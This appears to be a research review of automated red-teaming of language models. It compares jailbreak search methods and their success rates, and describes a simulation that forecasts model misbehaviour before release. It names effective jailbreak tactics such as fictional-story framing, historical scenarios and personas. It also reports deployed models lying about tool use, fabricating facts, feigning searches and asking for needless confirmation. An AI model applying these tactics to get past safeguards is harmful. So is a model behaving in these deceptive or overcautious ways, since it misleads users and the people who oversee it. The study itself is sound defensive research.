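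The revisionist persona also had an advantage that has little to do with expertise. Deng and colleagues think it worked because it set requests in earlier periods of history. "Historical scenario" was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles, so the persona made the attacker use an effective tactic all the time instead of occasionally. The versions with changing personas are a fairer comparison because they average over about 200 personas. In those versions, expert personas succeeded with 23% of prompts and user personas with 15%, though the user personas' prompts were somewhat more varied.

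The two fixed user personas barely improved on RainbowPlus. If the 2,000 prompts were independent, a difference of 2 points would be fairly unusual by chance alone, but ten prompts in each round come from the same parent, so the results are less certain. With the yoga instructor persona, at least one prompt succeeded in 40% of rounds, compared with 44% for RainbowPlus alone. When Deng and colleagues removed RainbowPlus's own instructions and left only the changing user personas, the success rate fell to 8%.

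The experiment compares expert and user personas as two ways of disguising a harmful request, so it has little bearing on searches that start from ordinary queries. Every version started from the same harmful requests and told the attacker to write a harmful prompt, so the "users" are people with harmful aims and everyday biographies. In one successful prompt, a concerned mother asks how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Deng and colleagues say that their method isn't designed to imitate what people with these backgrounds would really write, and that the personas can be stereotyped.

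### Is it the seed or the mutation?

A search's success depends partly on the seed and partly on the changes made to it. Two studies from 2026 help separate these effects because neither uses the target's responses to guide the changes.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. They first sent these unaltered to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which between them complied 7 times out of 194, according to a majority of three automated judges. Their software then altered the requests at random in seven ways, such as swapping a word for a synonym, removing an adjective or paraphrasing the whole request. After filtering out versions that were ungrammatical, unnatural or too far from the original in meaning, they sent the remaining 1,836 prompts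 to both models.

The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with an altered version. Three researchers checked every case and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%. In 159 cases, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. In many others, the model hadn't really complied.

In a sample of 150 altered prompts that had passed the filters, 89% kept the harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged ones did. A model is much more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so searching for failures selects the alterations that removed the harmful intent. A fuzzer that keeps flagged prompts and mutates them again could drift further into harmless requests while its recorded success rate rises.

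The study's figures also allow a rough comparison of seeds with mutations. Mutated versions of requests that the models had refused produced 19 confirmed failures in 3,417 queries (counting each model separately), or about 0.6%. The 194 queries that used unaltered requests produced 7 apparent failures, which nobody checked. Among flagged prompts that kept their harmful intent, 22% were real failures. At that rate, one or two of the 7 would be real, or just under 1% of the 194 queries. Random mutation may therefore have found no more failures per query than the unaltered requests did, but the numbers are far too small to be sure, and the mutated prompts came only from requests that the models had already refused.

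Mutation found failures in some requests that had seemed safe. Of 167 cases in which a model refused a request and at least one altered version was available, 11 produced a confirmed failure. Those requests had about 20 altered versions each on average. When Moshood and colleagues re-sent the flagged prompts four times, about 80% of the responses again counted as compliant. But they don't report re-sending the refused originals 20 times, so some of the 11 might have failed without mutation.

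Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, kept the requests fixed and varied only the mutation. They had a language model rewrite each of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark in 12 ways, then sent the rewrites to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. They counted a response as a success only if it was unsafe and relevant to the original request.

With the same seeds and one version of each, the success rate depended heavily on the choice of mutation. Placing the request in a fictional story worked for 70% of requests on GPT-3.5, 63% on DeepSeek and 47% on GPT-4 Turbo. Paraphrasing worked for less than 3% on every model, and disguising words with odd characters for less than 1%. The averages over all 12 mutations were between 7% and 15%.

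Bugnot and colleagues also tested all 132 ordered pairs of mutations. They counted a pair as useful if both changes were still detectable in the final prompt and the pair did better than either mutation alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair improved the success rate on all three models. Formatting changes often ruined the mutation that followed. Stacking mutations without feedback therefore mostly wastes queries, at least on these fairly old models.

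Moshood and colleagues' synonyms and Bugnot and colleagues' fictional stories are both "mutations", but only the stories add an idea about how to get past a refusal. A fictional story is a known human tactic, and Yu and colleagues would have put a template built on it in their pool of seeds. The same human knowledge can therefore count as part of the seed in one study and part of the mutation in another. Having an effective tactic somewhere in the search seems to help more than the harmful request itself, and changing the request's wording at random contributes very little.

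### Similar prompts are easier to block

A starting point that produces many successful attacks may produce only similar ones. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) assessed a wide range of jailbreak attacks. Methods that used initial seeds had high success rates, but their prompts resembled one another, and defences stopped them fairly easily. Methods that revised their prompts using feedback from the target held up better against defences.

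This fits the general complaint that seeded searches stay close to their seeds. If 500 successful prompts share most of a template, a developer can block them all by blocking the template, so the tester has in effect found one failure. That is a good reason to count different failures instead of successful prompts.

However, the comparison is between whole methods, and a method can use both seeds and feedback, as LLM-Fuzzer does. Feedback also doesn't guarantee prompts that are hard to block. PAIR uses it, but SmoothLLM still blocked most of PAIR's attacks in Addepalli and colleagues' tests. Attacks may be easy to block because they use a fixed template, and a search can start from real text without one.

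### Which comparisons survive

The success rates in these studies come from very different tests:

| Study | What changed between runs | Budget | Judge | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Rule for picking seeds, kinds of mutation | 50,000 queries for 100 requests | Trained classifier | Llama 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | Parts of the search | 4,000 queries for 200 requests | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | GPT-4o |
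| Dang and colleagues | List of harmful questions | 1,000 rounds | Llama Guard 3 | Small open models |
| Deng and colleagues | Persona | 2,000 prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Moshood and colleagues | Unaltered or mutated requests | 97 and 1,836 prompts per model | Three classifiers, then people | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Bugnot and colleagues | Kind of mutation | One version of each of 520 requests | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek |

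Comparing figures across the rows can be misleading. Automated judges counted one failure every 11 queries for Moshood and colleagues, who used random changes and no feedback on models far newer than GPT-4o. That would make random mutation almost twice as efficient as TurboFuzzLLM, which needed 20 queries per failure. After people checked the responses, the rate for Moshood and colleagues fell to one failure every 180 queries. Nobody knows how much the same check would change TurboFuzzLLM's figure.

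RainbowPlus's reported success rate also varies widely between papers. Dang and colleagues report an average of 81.1% over twelve models, while Deng and colleagues got 11% with the same method on GPT-4o. The targets differ, and the denominators seem to differ too, since Deng and colleagues counted every prompt the attacker wrote.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Using feedback to pick seeds clearly beats picking them at random. Expert personas find more failures than user personas in the same loop, with slightly less variety. The choice among lists of harmful questions usually matters less than the choice of tactic, but it can matter a lot on a resistant target. All of these results depend on automated judges, and most come from tests on models now several generations old.

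Fewer studies include an empty start in their comparisons. AutoRed tests generation with and without personas, but it scores the questions with a verifier and doesn't send them to a target model. None of these studies compares logged user queries with an empty start in the same loop. A company could do this with RainbowPlus by filling the archive from its own logs in one run and from a language model in another, then having people check the results of both.

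## What realism costs in success rate and variety

A red team that keeps its prompts close to real use rules out many possible attacks, so one would expect it to find fewer failures. Human-written prompts do perform poorly. Diao and colleagues found that human-written red-team prompts generally succeeded less than 10% of the time. In a user study for *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, no participant wrote a prompt whose response scored above 0.5 for toxicity. But these people had no automated search to help them. To measure the effect of realism alone, a tester has to keep the search the same and change only how strongly it favours realistic text.

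Two studies each control realism with a single setting. ASTPrompter's results suggest that likely prompts can be very effective, while Jailbreak-Zero's success rate falls as its prompts become more like what users write.

### Searching for likely failures

ASTPrompter, which Hardy and colleagues first posted in 2024, is based on adaptive stress testing, a method for finding faults in self-driving cars and robots. A tester can always make a simulated car crash with an improbable event, such as a pedestrian falling onto the bonnet, but learns little from it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures by rewarding the adversary both for causing a crash and for using probable events, such as a pedestrian stepping out slightly late.

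In ASTPrompter, the event is a piece of text $x$ that the attacker adds to a conversation $c$. The target continues with $y$, and the attacker's reward is:

$$w_1 H(y) + w_2 H(x, y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(x \mid c)}{\text{length}(x)}$$

$H$ is Llama Guard 3's estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe. The first term covers the reply alone. The second covers the whole exchange, because a reply such as "they all deserve it" can look harmless without the sentence before it. The third is the average log probability that the target assigns to the attacker's tokens, weighted by $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, halving the probability of every token lowers the total by 0.17, so the change helps the attacker only if the harm terms rise by more than that.

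Training starts from the harmless Reddit conversations described earlier. The attacker writes two continuations, the target replies to each, and the software trains the attacker to prefer the continuation with the higher reward. This repeats for up to three turns.

Hardy and colleagues tested the result on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of the target's replies that Llama Guard 3 considered more likely than not to be unsafe, and the typical perplexity of the attacker's text (the geometric mean):

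| Attacker | Unsafe replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 39 |
| Model fine-tuned on text known to draw toxic replies | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, which trains on its own successful prompts | 5.7% | 83 |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke a chatbot | 3.0% | 72 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 21 |

The ASTPrompter abstract reports a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but the two figures seem to come from comparisons with different methods. The 5.1 figure roughly matches the comparison with the fine-tuned model, whose prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The 2.1 figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, in which ASTPrompter had 6.8 times the success rate. The factor of 2.1 applies to each token, so a typical 20-token prompt would be about three million times more likely.

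ASTPrompter therefore didn't have to give up likelihood to beat AdvPrompter. But when Hardy and colleagues varied $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, they found a trade-off within their own method. When likelihood had little weight, the attacker elicited more unsafe text, but its prompts were less probable.

They also found that, for every attacker in the table, the likelier prompts succeeded more often. This is compatible with their other finding, though it seems to contradict it. An attacker's least likely prompts may be jumbled, and a model that continues jumbled text may produce more jumbled text. But an attacker rewarded only for harm won't necessarily write likelier prompts.

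The choice of attacker model mattered more than small differences in perplexity. In a transfer test against Llama, replies to an attacker built from Mistral 7B had an average unsafeness score of 0.70, compared with 0.23 for an attacker built from Llama. The perplexities were almost equal, at about 25 and 24. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's original training lacked safety measures that Llama's included.

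These results are limited mainly by the targets, which had no safety tuning and only continued text. Such a model writes whatever tends to follow on the internet, so an attacker can get unsafe text by steering the conversation towards politics, sex or swearing, as ASTPrompter's attackers did. Developers train chat assistants to refuse many harmful requests, and probably concentrate on the wordings they think most likely. Likely prompts may therefore be much less effective against an assistant.

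Hardy and colleagues intend the method for this earlier stage of training. They argue that likely prompts make better negative examples. In a small test, training GPT-2 on such examples made its replies to two sets of attacks roughly half as unsafe.

### Generating from policies

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University tested safety-trained chat models in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026). They gave their attacker, Google's Gemma 3 27B, only the name and definition of a kind of harm from Llama Guard's 14 policies, which cover subjects such as violent crime, privacy and elections. The attacker wrote 20,000 prompts for each policy. Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success only if Llama Guard 3 judged all five answers unsafe. This is far stricter than requiring one success in many tries.

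Hu and colleagues use three measures besides the success rate. With $P$ policies and prompts in one language, they are:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} [s_p > 0.1] \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} n_p \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{users}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

Coverage is the share of policies whose success rate $s_p$ is above 10% after the software discards near-copies. The bracket equals 1 if $s_p$ is above 10% and 0 otherwise. Diversity is the average of $n_p$, the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for policy $p$. The software counts topics by grouping prompts with similar meanings.

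Fidelity is the perplexity of real users' prompts divided by that of the generated prompts. Both perplexities come from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. A fidelity of 1 means that the generated prompts are as predictable as the users' prompts, and 0.5 means that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity.

To make the prompts more realistic, Hu and colleagues blend the attacker with a model trained on user prompts. For each new token, the software draws from a mixture of the two models' probabilities:

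$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attacker}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{user}}$$

If the attacker gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the user model gives it 0.1, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 gives it 0.42. The attacker still has most of the influence. Even so, the success rate fell considerably:

| $\alpha$ | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
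| 0.1 | 9 of 14 | 18.9% | 189 | 0.483 |
| 0.2 | 8 of 14 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |

With the blend at 0.2, the attacker succeeded 40% less often and its prompts were about 10% less varied, while fidelity rose by 5%. Hu and colleagues call these losses minor, but the prompts still had roughly twice the perplexity of real ones, so the blend brought them only slightly closer to what users write.

### What fine-tuning recovers

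The blend interferes with an attacker that has never learned to write in a user's style, but fine-tuning can teach it to do so. Hu and colleagues trained the attacker to prefer one prompt in each pair of its own prompts. Pairing successful prompts with failed ones teaches it to succeed. For variety, they first repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar successful prompts. For fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts had succeeded but one had much lower perplexity under the user model.

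| What the training aimed for | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and variety | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone made the prompts less like users' prompts, just as ASTPrompter's attacker drifted when likelihood had little weight. Adding the fidelity pairs raised fidelity by 28% and reduced successes by only 9%, a much better tradeoff than the blend's. An attacker can evidently find other prompts that work and are more predictable, if it has a chance to learn.

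The attacker trained for all three aims did better than the original on every measure. It had also learned from many scored prompts, so the improvement took extra queries. Hu and colleagues call this result Pareto optimal, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse, but their experiment can't rule out a better attacker. Among the fine-tuned attackers, more realism or variety always came with a lower success rate.

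Fine-tuning the attacker also helped against a target that kept improving. Over two rounds, the researchers trained the target to refuse the prompts they had found, then retrained the attacker against the new version. The fine-tuned attacker still succeeded with 39.4% of its prompts, on about 306 topics per policy. In the equivalent test, an attacker without fine-tuning fell to 13.7% and 165 topics.

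*Jailbreak-Zero*'s most striking success rates, 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come from a different experiment that provides little evidence about realism. The attacker started from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench and wrote 1,000 prompts for each, without the blend or the fine-tuning. Two small models answered every prompt five times. For each request, the researchers sent the 30 prompts with the most unsafe answers to the real target and counted a success if any of them worked.

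Both targets date from 2024. On GPT-5, the same method succeeded on 14.0% of requests with minimal reasoning and 23.0% with low reasoning. It succeeded on none with medium reasoning, but the service rejected most of those prompts with an error before the model could respond, so this figure reflects OpenAI's filters as well as the model.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. ASTPrompter's main result compares one method with others, and a better method can improve both success rate and likelihood. Jailbreak-Zero's success rate falls when a setting is changed within one method. Hardy and colleagues also found a trade-off when they changed a setting in the same way.

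The targets also differ. Safety training probably removes many of the easy failures that ASTPrompter found close to ordinary conversation, so Jailbreak-Zero's attacker has to search for prompts further from ordinary use.

The studies also define "likely" differently. ASTPrompter counts text as likely if the target model might have written it. Such models learn from internet text that contains plenty of insults and sexual content, so harmful text can score well. Jailbreak-Zero counts a prompt as likely if a typical ShareGPT user might have written it, and most of those users were presumably asking for harmless things. Blending in the user model may therefore push the attacker towards harmless requests as well as natural wording, in which case part of the 40% loss comes from the subject matter.

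A tester could check this by training the user model only on real harmful requests from chat logs and repeating the experiment. If the success rate then did not fall as $\alpha$ rose, the wording of real users would not be the cause of the weaker attacks.

### The same attacks with and without a limit

A third study avoids some of these problems by running the same attacks twice. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. They used the counts to calculate a simple form of perplexity and set a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would fall under. They then adapted each attack to stay within this limit, for example by rejecting any change to a suffix that would exceed it.

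When researchers imposed a fluency limit on attacks, the strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% to 82% across ten open models and 300 HarmBench requests. This attack puts the request in a template and uses random search to find a suffix that helps. GCG fell from 28% to 24%, while PAIR, whose prompts were already in fluent English, stayed at 13%. The first two attacks, which originally had no fluency constraint, still succeeded more often than PAIR under the limit.

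The success rate fell much further under a stricter limit. On Llama 2 7B, the random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63% under the original limit. In a test with 50 requests, the rate reached only about 25% under the stricter one. A developer who used the stricter limit as a filter would reject about 5% of ordinary text.

This is good evidence that a tester can rule out the most obvious gibberish with little loss, but it isn't evidence about prompts that resemble real use. The limit applies only to neighbouring tokens, so a suffix can pass if its tokens often occur next to each other, even if the whole suffix makes no sense.

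### Success against variety

Raising the success rate also tends to reduce variety, as it did when Perez and colleagues' attacker kept asking about invisibility. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by splitting the task. They first had a language model write separate goals, each with its own test of success, based on thousands of human attempts to provoke a chatbot. They then trained an attacker to write prompts for these goals.

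They multiplied several rewards together, so that a low score on one would drag down the rest:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{similarity}} \times R_{\text{novelty}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The similarity reward keeps the attacker's first prompt for a goal close to an example attack. The attacker then tries the same goal several more times, and the novelty reward compares each attempt with the earlier ones. In the full version, before comparing prompts, the software removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its goal, so that mostly style and tactics remain. Two satirical articles about different crimes would then count as nearly the same attack.

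Beutel and colleagues used a length reward to favour short prompts because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text. They also thought that real people were more likely to come across short, simple attacks.

The table shows their jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate is the share of prompts whose responses OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, and higher variety scores mean the prompts were less alike.

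| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and similarity reward, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, novelty reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, novelty of style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

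Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the goals and the similarity reward made the prompts about five times as varied but lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points. The later steps added more variety and lowered the success rate by a few more points, though success rates differed between training runs by about as much as they differ between these rows.

In further experiments, the similarity reward increased variety more than the separate tests of success did. Each goal came with its own example, and an attacker that has to stay close to thousands of different examples can't converge on a single prompt. Although a single seed may well narrow a search, thousands of varied seeds can make it broader than a search without seeds.

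When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the response met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt method and 3% for the two methods with several attempts. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier, whatever the goal. In a separate test on prompt injections, success was measured only by whether the attacker met the goal. It succeeded 42% of the time with the general novelty reward and 35% with the style novelty reward, so extra variety of style again lowered success modestly.

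Too little variety can also make an attack fail. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper and colleagues trained attackers whose prompts drew toxic text 31% of the time on average, while less than 1% of the target's ordinary output was toxic. When they removed the reward for diversity, the attacker settled on prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of them worked.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, train for the two aims one after the other. In the first stage, the attacker learns only to write prompts that differ in wording and meaning, and a second model paraphrases them. The second stage rewards prompts for the most toxic of several responses, while a penalty that weakens over time keeps the attacker near what it learned before. To choose between versions, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of variety $D$ and toxicity $T$:

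$$\frac{2DT}{D + T}$$

This lowers the combined score when the two scores are unequal. An attacker that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, ToxiPrompt outscored CALM, the best of four rivals, mostly on variety of wording. ToxiPrompt scored 0.97 for variety and 0.65 for toxicity, a harmonic mean of 0.78, while CALM scored 0.77 and 0.61, a mean of 0.68. Three people also rated a small sample, 20 of each method's most harmful responses, and gave ToxiPrompt an average of 0.85 and CALM 0.52.

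Lee and Lee didn't measure realism, but one of their scores suggests that ToxiPrompt may have made prompts less realistic. Of all the two-word sequences in its prompts, 95% were unique, compared with 65% for the next best method. Real users often repeat phrases such as "how do I", so a large set of realistic prompts would probably score much lower. Several of the published examples also contain text in languages other than English. A tester who rewards unusual wording without limit may get variety that no group of users would produce.

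*Active Attacks* (2025) measures variety by the category of harm instead, and also reports prompts that are both toxic and varied. Odd wording alone can't raise a category score, but any score based on a method's own output leaves out attacks the method never tries. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that its trained attacker has missed.

### Do the scores measure realism?

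All these estimates of how much realism reduces success rate and variety depend on how the researchers measured realism. Many still use perplexity. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, treats prompts with lower perplexity as more natural.

In Hardy and colleagues' results, too, machine text had lower perplexity than human writing. The typical perplexity was 21 for text from the untrained model and 72 for prompts written by people.

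Jailbreak-Zero's fidelity score is better because it uses a model trained on user prompts, but the score has no upper limit. It rises above 1 if the generated prompts are more predictable than the real ones, so a dull prompt can outscore a real one. The highest average was 0.553, well below that point. The score also doesn't measure whether the prompts cover the range of things users write, so a thousand copies of one common question would score very well.

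ShareGPT doesn't represent all users, either. Its users chose which conversations to share, and people probably share impressive answers more often than dull or embarrassing exchanges. Hu and colleagues also used only English prompts, and a measure built mainly on English can work badly for other languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their harmful requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29% of the German ones and 69% of the Finnish ones, so it would mistake ordinary Finnish for an attack.

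Text that resembles user messages on the surface can still come from quite different behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models play the user in coding and writing tasks taken from WildChat. Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

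On a scale where 0 means no difference, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Yet when the researchers compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. The study used ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how realistic attacks are, but it shows that a text-based score can miss a large gap in behaviour.

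The gap also appears in single messages. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language-model judge gave 998 real WildChat messages an average score of 4.07 for resembling a user, and gave a strong model's reconstructions of the same messages 2.94. The two sets differed most in how they paced information.

Asking people whether prompts sound natural avoids some of these problems. The software in *How Toxic Can You Get?* repeatedly rephrases seed prompts to make the target's responses more toxic. It drew more toxic responses than the baselines with the same testing budget, and human raters still found its prompts natural and much more fluent than adversarial attacks. But a rater who sees one prompt at a time can judge only whether somebody might write it, not how many people would.

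## Which method predicts how a model fails in real use

A developer with access to real conversations can count how often users write a given kind of prompt instead of guessing from the prompt's style. OpenAI has used such conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method it calls deployment simulation, and has checked the forecasts after release. The results are the most direct evidence so far on which prompts predict failures in real use.

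### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after the sampled message in each conversation. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model, grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

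Suppose a user asked the old model for a lasagne recipe, got one, and then asked for a version without meat. The simulation keeps the old model's recipe and has the new model answer the second message. The new model continues a conversation it might have handled differently from the start, and the simulation doesn't show how the user would have reacted to its reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement.

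The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a chatbot may well choose a Temporary Chat or opt out, so the sample could contain too few of them.

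### Both sets of prompts are real

The main alternative to these forecasts is a test set called Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI picked them because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

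The study therefore compares representative prompts with selected ones, not real prompts with synthetic ones. It doesn't show how well prompts that a model wrote without seeds would have predicted the same rates.

Selection makes a huge difference to the failure rate, and the size of the difference varies by subject. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Rate in real use | Ratio |
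|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.005% | None |

The ratio of the test-set rate to the rate in real use is about 20 times as large for violence as for sexual content, so a developer can't divide every test-set rate by the same number to get the rate in real use. Violence was more common than sexual content in the test set, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common as violence.

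### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

Before a release, developers most need to know which kinds of misbehaviour will increase. Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

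The gap comes from only two subjects. Of the five extra correct predictions, three were about extremism and two were about help with violent wrongdoing. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts in the Challenging Prompts, so the test set predicted no change in all three cases, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. A larger set of extremism prompts might have closed much of the gap.

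For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, about as often as expected from random guessing. But small changes matter less, and many may be noise.

Some of the simulation's correct predictions are also based on very few cases. Its estimate for extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4. If each simulation covered about 200,000 turns, that is an increase of about one case.

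### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer who has already released a model can make an even simpler forecast by assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This also uses representative data, since the old model's rate is measured on real traffic, but it needs no simulation.

Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption, and they didn't (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average. The average comes from a scoring rule called negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is:

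$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

A lower score is better. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. Under this rule, underestimating a rate by half costs about ten times as much when the real rate is 100 per 100,000 as when it is 10, so a few common kinds of misbehaviour largely decide the result. Some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 turns, were:

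| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which a forecast based on the old rate could not have done. But it predicted far too few fabricated facts. For disallowed content, its forecast was too low in 8 of the 11 categories, and forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it reassures the developer.

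The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer prediction.

For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only rates that changed, and using the old rate assumes no change. Before release, nobody knows which rates will change this much. The simulation is still worth running, because a developer who relies on the old rate will never predict an increase.

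Two of the headline figures are also less impressive when compared with a forecast that assumes no change. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Lies about tools are much more common than extremism in every model, so any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5.

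The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts results into rates by fitting a line for each subject to the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were better for six of the nine subjects (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcome. Three points are also few for fitting a line. For instance, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

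The team didn't make its final forecasts entirely in advance. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered the final set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The first set didn't significantly beat either rival.

### The prompts caused less error than the tools

A simulation can go wrong because users have changed what they write, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. The researchers separated these by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, once with conversations from GPT-5.2's users and once with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the two simulated rates and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate after release:

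$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using older conversations. The second is the error from the simulated setting, since the prompts and model are correct and only the surroundings differ. These errors can cancel, so the forecast looks perfect if older conversations halve the estimate and the setting doubles it.

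The setting caused most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the product may explain some of this. This variation is a reason to use the most recent conversations available.

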